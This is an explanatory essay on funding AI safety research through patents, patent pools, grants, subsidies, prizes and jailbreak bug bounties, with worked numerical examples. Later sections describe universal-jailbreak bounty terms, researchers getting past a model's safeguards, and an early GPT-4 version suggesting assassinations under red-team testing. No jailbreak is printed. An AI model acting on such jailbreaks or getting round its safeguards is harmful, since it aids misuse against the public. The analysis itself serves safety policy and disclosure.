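In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively against anyone who does not make or threaten a claim against it, help others to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". Dennis Crouch objects on the patent-law blog Patently-O that OpenAI defines neither "defensively" nor harm, which leaves it plenty of room to sue. IBM's 2005 promise not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software was irrevocable. OpenAI also had few patents to give up, and Crouch suspects that it protects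 its most valuable methods as trade secrets.

The condition about harm could help safety somewhat, since OpenAI might invoke it against a company that sold a patented attack tool to people who abuse OpenAI's models. But its wording is vague, so it could also worry an honest researcher who embarrassed OpenAI by exposing a flaw.

Several of OpenAI's competitors have gone further and agreed to share patents. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced its launch in April 2026 with Anthropic, the biotechnology company Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft as founding board members. It aims to save members the cost of negotiating over patents and protect them from companies that buy patents in order to sue. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties. By November there were 11 members, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026), but OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia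 and xAI had not joined.

Each member licenses the others to use its patents on foundation models, which are models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks without complete retraining. The licence also covers supporting software if it was designed or substantially modified mainly for a qualifying purpose. Legal 500 lists "safety mechanisms, capability controls, or oversight capabilities" among these purposes, and testing and monitoring models also qualify. The licence excludes hardware, user interfaces and end-user applications, so it would probably cover a refusal method inside a model but not an age check in a shopping app.

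The number of safeguard patents that SAIL covers is unclear. The foundation said at launch that its members had filed or acquired over 33,000 patent families (groups of related patents on one invention) since 2019. Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP* reports that the total passed 62,000 when Canon joined. These totals include patents on many other subjects. Scherer cites an analysis in which only 4.3% of IBM's portfolio and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify for the licence, compared with 41% of Anthropic's much smaller one. None of these figures separates safeguards from other AI inventions, so they cannot show whether patents already pay for much safety research.

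### Whether free sharing removes the reward

SAIL members charge each other no royalties, so if the finder and all seven rivals were members, the finder would again lose £1m. Members may license their patents to outsiders on other terms, according to Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained*. If four of the seven rivals were members, the finder could therefore still charge the other three. It would collect £1.5m if all three paid, leaving a profit of £0.5m. To break even, it would need to detect about 67% of the outsiders using the safeguard, up from 29%.

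Members get each other's safeguards free whether or not they invent any of their own, and Legal 500 notes that a company with no patents can join on the same terms. The arrangement helps finished safeguards spread but gives members no extra reason to develop new ones.

SAIL could even lower the royalties that outsiders pay. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that SAIL's published terms may be setting a new benchmark for AI patent licences. Members agree not to argue in outside disputes that the zero rate shows what a patent is worth. According to Mondaq, nobody has yet tested how this agreement affects non-members, and an outsider facing a claim would have a strong reason to cite the zero rate.

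A specialist firm that earns its income by licensing safeguards can stay out of SAIL. If it joined, it would grant a permanent licence that would continue even if it left SAIL and would bind any later owner of the patents. The licence it received would usually end when it left, though a member that has paid its fees for at least three years can keep part of it. Patents therefore remain a possible source of income for small firms and universities outside SAIL. The large developers that have joined appear to value freedom from lawsuits more than royalties from one another.

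### Patents as a way to control dangerous techniques

A patent owner can attach conditions to a licence, and some writers propose using such conditions to make AI safer. In Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023), Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner explain a plan they published in *Science* with Megan Doerr. Developers would share models and training data free under a licence with ethical conditions, such as labelling deepfakes or reporting bias. The same conditions would apply to anything built from the shared material. The developers would also give their enforcement rights to a partly governmental body, which could fine offenders and issue recalls. Schmit and Wagner call it a "troll for good", after the patent trolls that buy patents and make money from lawsuits.

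The plan could adapt faster than legislation, since the community could revise the licence whenever a new danger appeared. Schmit and Wagner expect that companies would find it harder to stay out as the stock of shared models and data grew. They leave open who would run the enforcement body and where it would sit. The plan also depends on developers sharing something valuable enough that others will accept the conditions to get it. Those conditions, such as a ban on stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, would deter people who worry about lawsuits but not someone planning a crime.

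Calvin and Leung earlier suggested that companies could pool their patents and admit only members that met shared ethical standards. They warned that a joint refusal to license could break competition law. SAIL shows that leading developers can organise a pool, but its founders did not use it in this way. None of its grounds for ending a membership or suspending a licence is aimed at unsafe AI development. Mondaq lists them as withdrawal, a change of control, non-payment, breach of certain warranties, and a "defensive suspension", which is mainly a response to patent lawsuits and challenges by a member.

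A more drastic idea is to patent a dangerous technique and license it to nobody. The inventor would not have to build the system, because American law grants patents on inventions that exist only on paper if the description is good enough for others to follow. The patent could keep law-abiding companies from using the technique for up to 20 years.

However, only new inventions can be patented, so it is usually too late to patent a technique that is already public. Patenting a secret technique would publish it, teaching it to criminals and to developers in countries where the patent has no force. The owner would also need enough money to sue some of the richest companies in the world. Those companies would probably respond by patenting more of their own methods, which would disclose research they now keep private. The owner could not keep the technique from the US government, which has the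 right to use patented inventions for a fee.

This approach suits jailbreaks very badly. It might suit a harmful product feature that is profitable, easy to see and of little use to criminals, such as a chatbot design that keeps users talking for longer than they want.

### Trade secrets

A company that wants to avoid publication can keep its safeguard as a trade secret. This requires no application, and protection lasts as long as the secret does. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but a rival that discovers the same method independently can use it freely.

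In the example, secrecy reduces M to almost nothing and leaves the finder with its original £1m loss. Secrecy therefore works only for research that already pays for itself inside one company. Other developers may repeat the work, and outsiders cannot check whether the safeguard does what the company claims.

The finder could instead keep its method secret but license it to the seven rivals under confidentiality contracts, and still collect £3.5m. Suppose M is £7m if the method becomes public and each rival has an independent 5% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 30%, and the expected misuse cost is about £2.1m. Society's expected gain is £3.9m, compared with a loss of £1m under the patent. This result depends heavily on the invented 5%, and the finder would face Arrow's problem again, because rivals would want to see the method before paying for it.

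Selling the filter as a service avoids part of that problem. Developers could send prompts and answers to the finder's servers, which would run the filter and return the result. Developers could try the filter before buying without learning how it works, and the finder would know who was using it. But developers would have to trust another company with their users' conversations, and this approach would suit filters much better than training techniques.

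### Legal limits on outside testing

Intellectual property law can also make safety research harder. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but researchers working on someone else's computer system need permission from its owner or operator, so the exemption is little help to anyone who wants to test a hosted model against its developer's wishes.

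In the Copyright Office rulemaking that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would let researchers bypass the access controls on generative AI systems to look for bias, and share the methods they used. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the office refused because the developers' own terms of service and safety rules, rather than technical locks, were holding researchers back, and an exemption could not change those terms or rules. The office said that it was not judging the value of the research, and that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

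The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets the timetable for the round now under way. Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents' submissions and replies are due by March 2027. The office intends to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider afresh. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Even with a new exemption for AI research, a developer could still close the account of a researcher who broke its terms, which is the obstacle the office identified in 2024.

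## The case for public grants and open publication

Patents offer little reward for basic theory or for finding weaknesses in models. Supporters of public grants want governments to fund such research directly and let everyone use the results for free.

In the invented example, a £2m grant moves the cost of the safeguard from the finder to taxpayers. If the finder publishes the safeguard, society still gains £6m minus the misuse cost, M, so the grant is worth making only if M is below £6m. The total would be the same if a university did the work instead.

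A patent produces the same total only if all seven rivals pay the royalty. Free publication also reaches developers that can't afford it, and nobody has to catch companies that use the method secretly.

There is some reason to think new methods are needed soon. On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter to a parliamentary committee from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If AISI is right, refining those techniques may not be enough.

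OpenAI also wants more research outside the large companies. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues that it is well placed to do work that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but that companies like it have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. It wants independent teams to explore theories that don't fit any company's plans, partly because today's dominant methods might not keep improving as expected.

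### The Alignment Project

AISI's fund for this kind of work, the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with about £15m. The total had reached £27m by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. The funded projects came from eight countries.

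Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and the average was about £450,000 if the whole £27m went to the 60 projects. Recipients could also get computing power and advice from AISI's own researchers. The selection process had four steps, which AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes:

1. Applicants sent a short proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget.
2. AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to practical results, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to pass on all five counts.
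3. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert whom AISI assigned to them.
4. A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full applications. Each of the fund's backers could also score them by its own criteria.

AISI received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most one in 13 succeeded. These figures show that many researchers want the money, but not how many of the rejected projects deserved it or got it elsewhere.

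Several winners work on subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. In one example of safety by design, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero aims to make the checking component as unlikely as possible to pursue goals of its own. Another project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, uses incentive theory to study what rules should apply to AI systems once people are using them.

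None of the five criteria covers what attackers could learn from a project. The feasibility criterion mentions risks, but it is about whether the researchers can do what they propose. This omission matters because the fund accepts research into new threats as well as work on defences. A funder following Farquhar and colleagues would add M to each proposal's budget before comparing proposals.

AISI and the government both said that a second round would open in summer 2026. AISI now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty is a particular problem for basic theory, which can take many years. A professor can't easily promise a doctoral student four years of work based on one round of grants that mostly last six months to two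 years.

AISI has also run smaller programmes. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks. A separate Challenge Fund offered £5m in total, as Turner reports in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*.

### Public money in other countries

The US equivalent of AISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of about $10m a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV). The Alignment Project's first round alone was worth about $36m.

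The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides about a quarter of federal support for research at American universities. Its research budget was $7.18bn in the 2026 financial year, the same as in 2024. But Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that its six traditional research divisions lost 16% of their money over those two years, while a newer division for technology and business partnerships gained 46%. The NSF also held back $1.4bn of its 2026 research money. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* relays a New York Times report that the Trump administration wanted to redirect that money to priorities such as AI and quantum computing.

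More money for AI does not necessarily mean more money for AI safety. Kovac reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. He also promised $5bn to help scientists use AI, rather than to make AI safe. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget yet, and the temporary funding law expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

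Canada set up its own AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50m over five years, and the institute also backs the Alignment Project. The European Union pays for research mainly through Horizon Europe, a general programme worth over €90bn between 2021 and 2027. AI safety projects compete for that money with every other subject, which makes the EU's spending on them hard to compare with a dedicated fund. In 2025 the European Commission proposed about €175bn for the programme's successor, so European research budgets may grow as American ones shrink.

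Governments face a version of the finder's problem. If British taxpayers pay for a published safeguard, American and Chinese developers can use it for free, so each government would rather another one paid. An international fund spreads the cost, but no country has to join.

### Who owns the results

A researcher can accept a public grant, publish the result and still stop others from using it. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities, non-profits and small businesses may patent inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a free licence, but only for its own purposes, so a commercial developer still needs the owner's permission. An agency can force the owner to license others in certain circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, but none did so in the law's first four decades.

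The table shows what could happen if the finder gets a £2m grant and keeps the patent rights.

| What the finder does (£m) | Finder | Other seven developers | Taxpayers | People whom attackers harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes and lets everyone use it | +1 | +7 | −2 | −M | 6 − M |
| Patents it and charges each rival £0.5m | +4.5 | +3.5 | −2 | −M | 6 − M |
| Patents it and licenses nobody | +1 | 0 | −2 | −M | −1 − M |

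If the finder charges royalties, the public has paid for work that the finder would have done anyway, because the patent alone would have earned it £2.5m. Refusing all licences is worse. Attackers can read the patent, but the other developers cannot use the safeguard. (The table ignores any customers that the finder takes from its rivals.)

Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act argue that university inventions usually need years of further investment, and that companies won't invest if competitors can copy the product. That argument makes sense for a drug that has to go through clinical trials, but it is less convincing for a new way of training a model to refuse harmful requests, which a developer could probably try within weeks of reading the paper.

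British universities also usually own what they invent with public grants. The Alignment Project follows this practice but keeps wider rights than the American government does. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the recipient owns the intellectual property, and the Project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. So the Project could in principle let all eight developers use a safeguard even if the university that invented it held a patent. AISI doesn't explain when it would do this. A promise to license safeguards free to any developer would be more useful than the power to do so.

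*The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), from the private charity Schmidt Sciences, explains that the organisation prefers to give money as a gift, with a simple letter, because a grant requires a signed contract with terms on matters such as intellectual property. Unless the letter covers patents, the university's ordinary policy will probably determine who can use any resulting invention.

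Open-access rules apply to research articles and leave any patents on the research in force. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, requires researchers to make their journal articles free to read as soon as they appear, and Horizon Europe has a similar rule. In 2022 the White House told American agencies to end the one-year delay they had allowed publishers. The standard Creative Commons licence that many funders prefer expressly excludes patent rights, so anyone may copy the description of a patented safeguard, but a developer who builds it may still infringe the patent.

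Open-access rules also generally let researchers decide whether to publish at all. Some funders go further. OpenAI expected grantees in an earlier programme of its own to make their results public when the grant ended. This prevents a grantee from keeping a useful safeguard secret, but it would also lead to the publication of a result whose M was £10m. The Alignment Project decides on publication limits case by case, so it could make a risk review a condition of a grant.

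Companies that apply to the Alignment Project may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in return for a share of the business. AISI warns that projects funded this way may face extra restrictions on commercially sensitive information. Investors will want to earn their money back, so they may prefer selling a safeguard to letting competitors use it for free.

### Work that would have happened anyway

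A grant achieves little if it pays for research that a company was about to do with its own money. Economists call this crowding out. Let q be the probability that the finder would have developed and published the safeguard without a grant. The expected gain to society from the grant is then

(1 − q) × (£6m − M)

If M is £1m and q is 20%, the grant is worth £4m. If q is 90%, it is worth £0.5m, although it still costs taxpayers £2m. A funder with a limited budget should therefore favour projects with a low q, even if others look more impressive.

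For its Challenge Fund, AISI asked for research that would not otherwise happen. Every applicant has a reason to claim this, and the funder can seldom check. Funders may do better to look at which research companies neglect. Judging by Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, grants for improving human feedback are more likely to replace private spending than grants for studying interactions between AI systems.

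Public money can also attract private money. Bloom and colleagues cite a study of defence research in which a 10% rise in government funding led to about 3% more private spending. Defence contractors often turn the funded technology into products they can sell, so the effect might be weaker for AI safety theory with no obvious product.

A company that would have done the work without a grant might still have kept the result secret. In that case, a grant that requires publication pays for wider use of the safeguard, which is worth £7m − M in the example. The company would accept only if the grant was worth more to it than keeping the result secret.

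### Committees and company donors

Grant committees may prefer projects that are sure to produce a paper. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to show that their idea was original and that it would work within the time and budget, which is hard for the most speculative theory. AISI says it has no preference between theory and experiments, or between quick and long-term results. But it warned people without relevant research experience that they were less likely to succeed. It also normally paid each month for work already done, which suits a university better than a small group with no savings.

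A funder could reduce this bias by reserving some money for proposals that reviewers disagree about, or by supporting promising people without specifying what they must produce. Both would lead to more failed projects, which a public body may find hard to defend.

Kratsios similarly complained that fewer American grants now aimed at groundbreaking ideas. He was defending a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. A temporary funding law is blocking the change, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). An appointee might approve a risky project that expert reviewers would turn down, but might just as easily reject research that embarrassed the government or a favoured company.

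Expert committees have conflicts of interest too, especially in a small field. Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which awarded his organisation a grant. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment.

Donations from companies raise a similar concern. OpenAI says that its contribution did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The dates make this plausible, since OpenAI was not among the announced backers when applications closed in autumn 2025. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were, and the fund's rules let every backer score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI stayed out of the selection by choice.

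Donors can influence research even if they never reject a proposal. A university team that hopes for another grant from a company, or relies on its computing credits, may avoid studying flaws in that company's products. Having several rival companies contribute to the same fund helps, because Anthropic has no reason to protect OpenAI from criticism. But it does not help with findings that would embarrass all of them, such as evidence that a safeguard they all use doesn't work. Public money with no company involvement is safer for that kind of research.

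### Whether safety grants speed up AI

A safety grant can also make AI more powerful. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four ways supporting alignment research could increase the danger from AI.

The relative progress problem is that a project may increase the power of AI systems more than their safety. For example, alignment researchers might discover a better way to train models, or more obedient models might help engineers build the next generation faster.

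Research can also create a false sense of security. A government might see that a method works on today's models and decide it needs no further precautions, even though the method will fail on more capable ones.

The "dangerous valley" problem is that research may make a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose that releasing a system brings its developer £10m and nobody else gains. An accident would cost £100m, of which the developer would pay £20m. The developer will release the system if the probability of an accident is below 50%, but society benefits only if it is below 10%. Research that cuts the probability from 60% to 30% therefore leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, at an expected net loss to society of £20m.

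Finally, a system that does what its developer wants is dangerous if the developer wants to do harm, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. They also point out that training a system to obey its users can increase misuse. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be helpful before training it to refuse harmful requests. Between those two stages, a tester posing as an opponent of AI got it to suggest assassinating named leaders in the field. Guest and colleagues note that nobody thinks OpenAI meant to release that version.

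Guest and colleagues mainly advise funding research that greatly reduces the risk of large-scale accidents and misuse but does relatively little to make AI more useful. Companies already pay for usefulness, so this also makes public money less likely to replace private spending. A funder with a large budget will eventually run short of such projects and can then reasonably support others. Guest and colleagues also suggest asking outside experts how a proposal could backfire, and sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing risks. They think these measures can make public support for alignment research very beneficial overall. But a funder cannot fix the dangerous valley alone, so they also suggest measures such as a regulator with the power to block a release.

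One of the Alignment Project's grants shows how difficult the advice is to follow. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. The project will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, AI companies will want to use it whether or not they care about safety. The project could therefore produce a large safety benefit, a large capability spillover or both, and a committee has to decide whether to fund it before anyone knows which.

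The fund's £27m is less than 1% of the $5bn or more that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024, so most grants will hardly affect the overall speed of progress. But a single idea can matter far more than its cost would suggest, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

The relative progress problem has also become more pressing since 2023. In its November letter, AISI wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that AI systems were much closer to improving themselves without human involvement. A model that follows instructions more reliably is therefore also more useful for building its successor. This strengthens the case for funding work that helps people detect or contain a badly behaved system, since that work does less to improve the system's engineering ability.

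## The case for subsidies, prizes and bounties

Many researchers who win public grants work outside the companies that build the most capable models. They may need a developer's permission, and a lot of its computing power, to test an idea on the systems people use. A government could pay the developers instead. Developers have the models, the records of how people misuse them and the staff who train them, so they can probably test and install a safeguard sooner than anyone else.

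A grant committee has to guess which projects will work, but a funder pays a prize or bounty only after somebody succeeds.

### Five ways to pay

In the running example, the finder loses £1m by developing the safeguard, so a payment has to be worth at least £1m to change its decision.

- A research tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on research. A 20% credit would give the finder £0.4m back on its £2m, and it would still lose £0.6m. It would need a 50% credit to break even.
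- A computing subsidy lets a company use powerful computers free or at a discount. If computing makes up half of the finder's costs, free computing is worth £1m to it.
- A prize goes to whoever produces a result that meets a published standard.
- An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, at a price agreed beforehand. Several governments and the Gates Foundation made one in 2009, worth $1.5bn, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. For the safeguard, a government could promise the finder £150,000 for each rival that installs it, or £1.05m if all seven do.
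- A bounty pays people who report flaws, usually in the payer's own product.

Tax credits and computing subsidies are push funding, and the other three are pull funding.

Tax credits are the simplest to run, because companies choose the projects. They also seem to work. Bloom and colleagues concluded that cutting the tax cost of research by 10% raises research spending by at least 10% in the long run. But an ordinary credit rewards a developer just as much for making its models more powerful as for making them safer.

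### What pull funding costs

Suppose the finder's project has only a 50% chance of working. The finder spends £2m either way, and gains £1m in its own products if the safeguard works. A prize of £3m would bring its gain from success to £4m, so it would break even with a 50% chance of success. The public would pay £3m half the time, or £1.5m on average. A grant of £1.5m would also make the finder break even, so the prize is no cheaper on average.

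The advantage of a prize is that the finder, which knows most about the project, has to risk its own money on its judgement. If its engineers privately thought the chance of success was 10%, a £3m prize would not tempt them, but they might accept a grant.

Developers competing for a prize may repeat each other's work. A second independent attempt would raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which is worth £2m across the eight developers and costs £2m. A third attempt would add only £1m of benefit for the same cost. (These figures leave out the misuse cost, M.)

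A small research group may not be able to enter, because it has to find the £2m before it can win anything. The funder also has to define success in advance. This is feasible for a safeguard, because outside testers can attack it for a few months before the funder pays anyone. A company may still build a safeguard that withstands those testers but fails against other attackers. Defining success is much harder for basic theory, where the most valuable result may be one that nobody thought to ask for.

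### Why a subsidy needs a duty to share

If success is certain, a £1m subsidy is enough to get the finder to do the work, and it costs taxpayers half as much as the £2m grant in the earlier example. But if the finder keeps the safeguard secret, society has spent £2m, half of it public money, on something worth £1m, and would have been better off if nobody had done the work.

The funder can avoid this by requiring the finder to share the result, but sharing brings back the misuse cost, M. Society then gains £6m − M, as it did with a grant.

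The finder would have a reason to share as little as possible. If secrecy would win it £0.5m of business from its rivals, it might meet its duty with a paper that leaves out the difficult step. The funder could hold back part of the money until another developer has made the safeguard work. A purchase commitment that pays for each installation does this automatically. The finder could then teach its seven rivals privately, which would keep M lower than publication would.

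### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

A computing subsidy has a further problem, because a developer can use the same computers to make its model safer or more powerful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Several developers race to produce a new AI system. Each buys computing power at a price r and splits it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. The results are

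p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

Here p is the system's performance and s is the odds that its developer avoids a disaster. An s of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B measure the developer's productivity at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra computing. The most important parameter is θ, the strength of the trade-off between safety and performance. When θ is above zero, a more powerful system takes more work to make safe.

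A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of the total performance of all the developers. In the main version of the model, any of them can cause a disaster, so two developers that are each 80% safe give a 64% chance of avoiding one. If σ is that overall chance, each developer tries to maximise

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every developer d.

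Substituting the first equation into the second shows what happens when computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it:

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α / X_p^(θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds of safety rise by about 19%. If θ is 2, they fall by about 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues found that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it.

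Nobody knows the value of θ for real AI systems. It could be negative if customers only buy safe products. Jensen and colleagues cite a mildly encouraging experiment in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew, but they think a substantial trade-off is more likely.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could instead subsidise a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the risk of disaster close to zero. The other developers can hardly compete, so the favoured one no longer has to concentrate on performance and can do much more safety work. This result depends on developers caring about winning the race and not about how powerful the winning system is. The subsidy would also give one company the market, a drawback the model does not include.

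A moderate subsidy can reduce safety, even when it goes to the more careful developer. Suppose two developers differ only in how much they would lose from a disaster. If the government halves the price of computing for the one with more to lose, that developer moves ahead, and its less careful rival cuts safety work to keep up. The careful developer may not be able to make up for that cut. If the subsidy goes to the less careful developer instead, it feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, and the careful one is less inclined to cut corners in response. In the model, subsidising the less careful developer is often the better choice, although this depends on the other parameters.

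The case for subsidising the careful developer is stronger if it is careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, while its rival thinks safety takes almost no effort. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the careful one is always better than subsidising the rival. It is not always better if their beliefs are closer or if any developer can cause a disaster.

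Helping a weaker developer catch up can also be dangerous. When the trade-off is fairly strong, a closer race pushes both sides to cut corners, so a moderate subsidy does more good if it goes to the leader. When the trade-off is very strong, it is best to subsidise nobody in one of the worked examples.

These results are theoretical, and the model contains no data on how companies have responded to real subsidies. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations exactly, so they had a computer search for the developers' best strategies at many chosen parameter values, and accepted a claim if it held at every value they tested. The model has one round, one input and a fixed set of developers who know each other's circumstances. It also leaves out copying, since each developer buys safety only for its own system.

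Tsoy's later model is more favorable to subsidies, but there the money pays only for safety training, whereas computing power can serve either purpose. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer a discount in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract would address the central problem in their model if the government could measure the safety it was buying.

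### Relabelling ordinary work as safety research

Requiring developers to use subsidised computers for safety research would not by itself ensure that they do more of it. A developer with 100 machines might already use 20 of them for safety research. If a government gives it another 20 for safety research only, the developer could move its existing safety work to the new machines and use all 100 of its own to make its model more powerful. It would then be obeying the rule but doing no more safety research than before.

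Tax credits can also reward developers for relabelling work or for doing what they would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends £10m a year on safety research and £90m on other development, and the government introduces a 20% credit for safety research. The developer collects £2m for work it was already doing. If it then reclassifies £20m of ordinary development as safety research, it collects £6m. If the credit covered only the increase over last year's spending, the government would save the first £2m but still pay £4m for the reclassified work.

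Bloom and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese firms relabelled a substantial amount of spending as research after a change in the tax rules. Tax inspectors have decades of experience in distinguishing research from other spending, but the boundary between safety research and other AI research is much less clear, as Delaney and colleagues noted. A developer could therefore honestly claim a tax credit for safety research on much of its normal work.

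A government could limit the credit to a short list of subjects that companies neglect, such as accidents caused by interactions between AI systems. This would make relabelling harder but would exclude useful subjects that officials had not thought of. Prizes and bounties largely avoid relabelling because the funder judges the result, regardless of how the company classified the cost.

### Bounties for dangerous flaws

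Bounties are a good way to reward the discovery of new weaknesses, which patents reward badly. AI companies already pay such bounties, and the terms of these bounties show how much control the payer can have over what happens to a result.

The programmes that pay the most look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests instead of just one. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of the company's latest model and safeguards. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Its earlier, invitation-only programme paid up to $15,000 and also covered non-biological weapons.

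OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The permanent programme grew out of the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, whose terms applied the agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Under those terms, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. A similar OpenAI bounty in 2025 also included chemical questions.

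Anthropic takes a different approach to jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak had exposed. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that security researchers could now report such jailbreaks through HackerOne, a firm that runs bounty programmes.

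The terms of this cyber channel come from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which criticises most of the existing arrangements.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment for a universal jailbreak | Up to $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
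| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing the jailbreak | Only with the company's consent, even after a fix | The agreement covers all findings | Allowed once the researcher and company agree the timing |
| Telling other developers | Only with the company's consent | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

None of the three both pays researchers and lets them warn other developers.

### The reasons for secrecy

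The biology programmes have reasons to be careful. A universal jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it could help someone build a weapon. The test questions are harmful, and a leaked set would no longer be a fair test. Anthropic also wants its bounty to give researchers a central, legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company has warned that without such channels that pay well, some people might sell what they find to criminals.

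Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous but argue that the agreements restrict researchers far more than this danger requires. Under traditional coordinated disclosure, researchers waited only a few months before publishing and could warn other affected companies privately in the meantime. Anthropic's biology terms have no end date and cover even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed. Researchers may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part, while Anthropic may publish their data whenever it likes.

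Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on all eight developers' models, and a fix is worth £1m to each. The developer running the bounty would pay up to £1m for the report. If the bounty agreement stops the researcher from telling the other seven, they together lose £7m of benefit. Secrecy keeps M low only until attackers find the jailbreak themselves, and the other seven models then have no defence against it.

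A jailbreak that one company has fixed might still work on another company's model. That could be a good reason to keep it secret, but it is also a strong reason to tell the other company.

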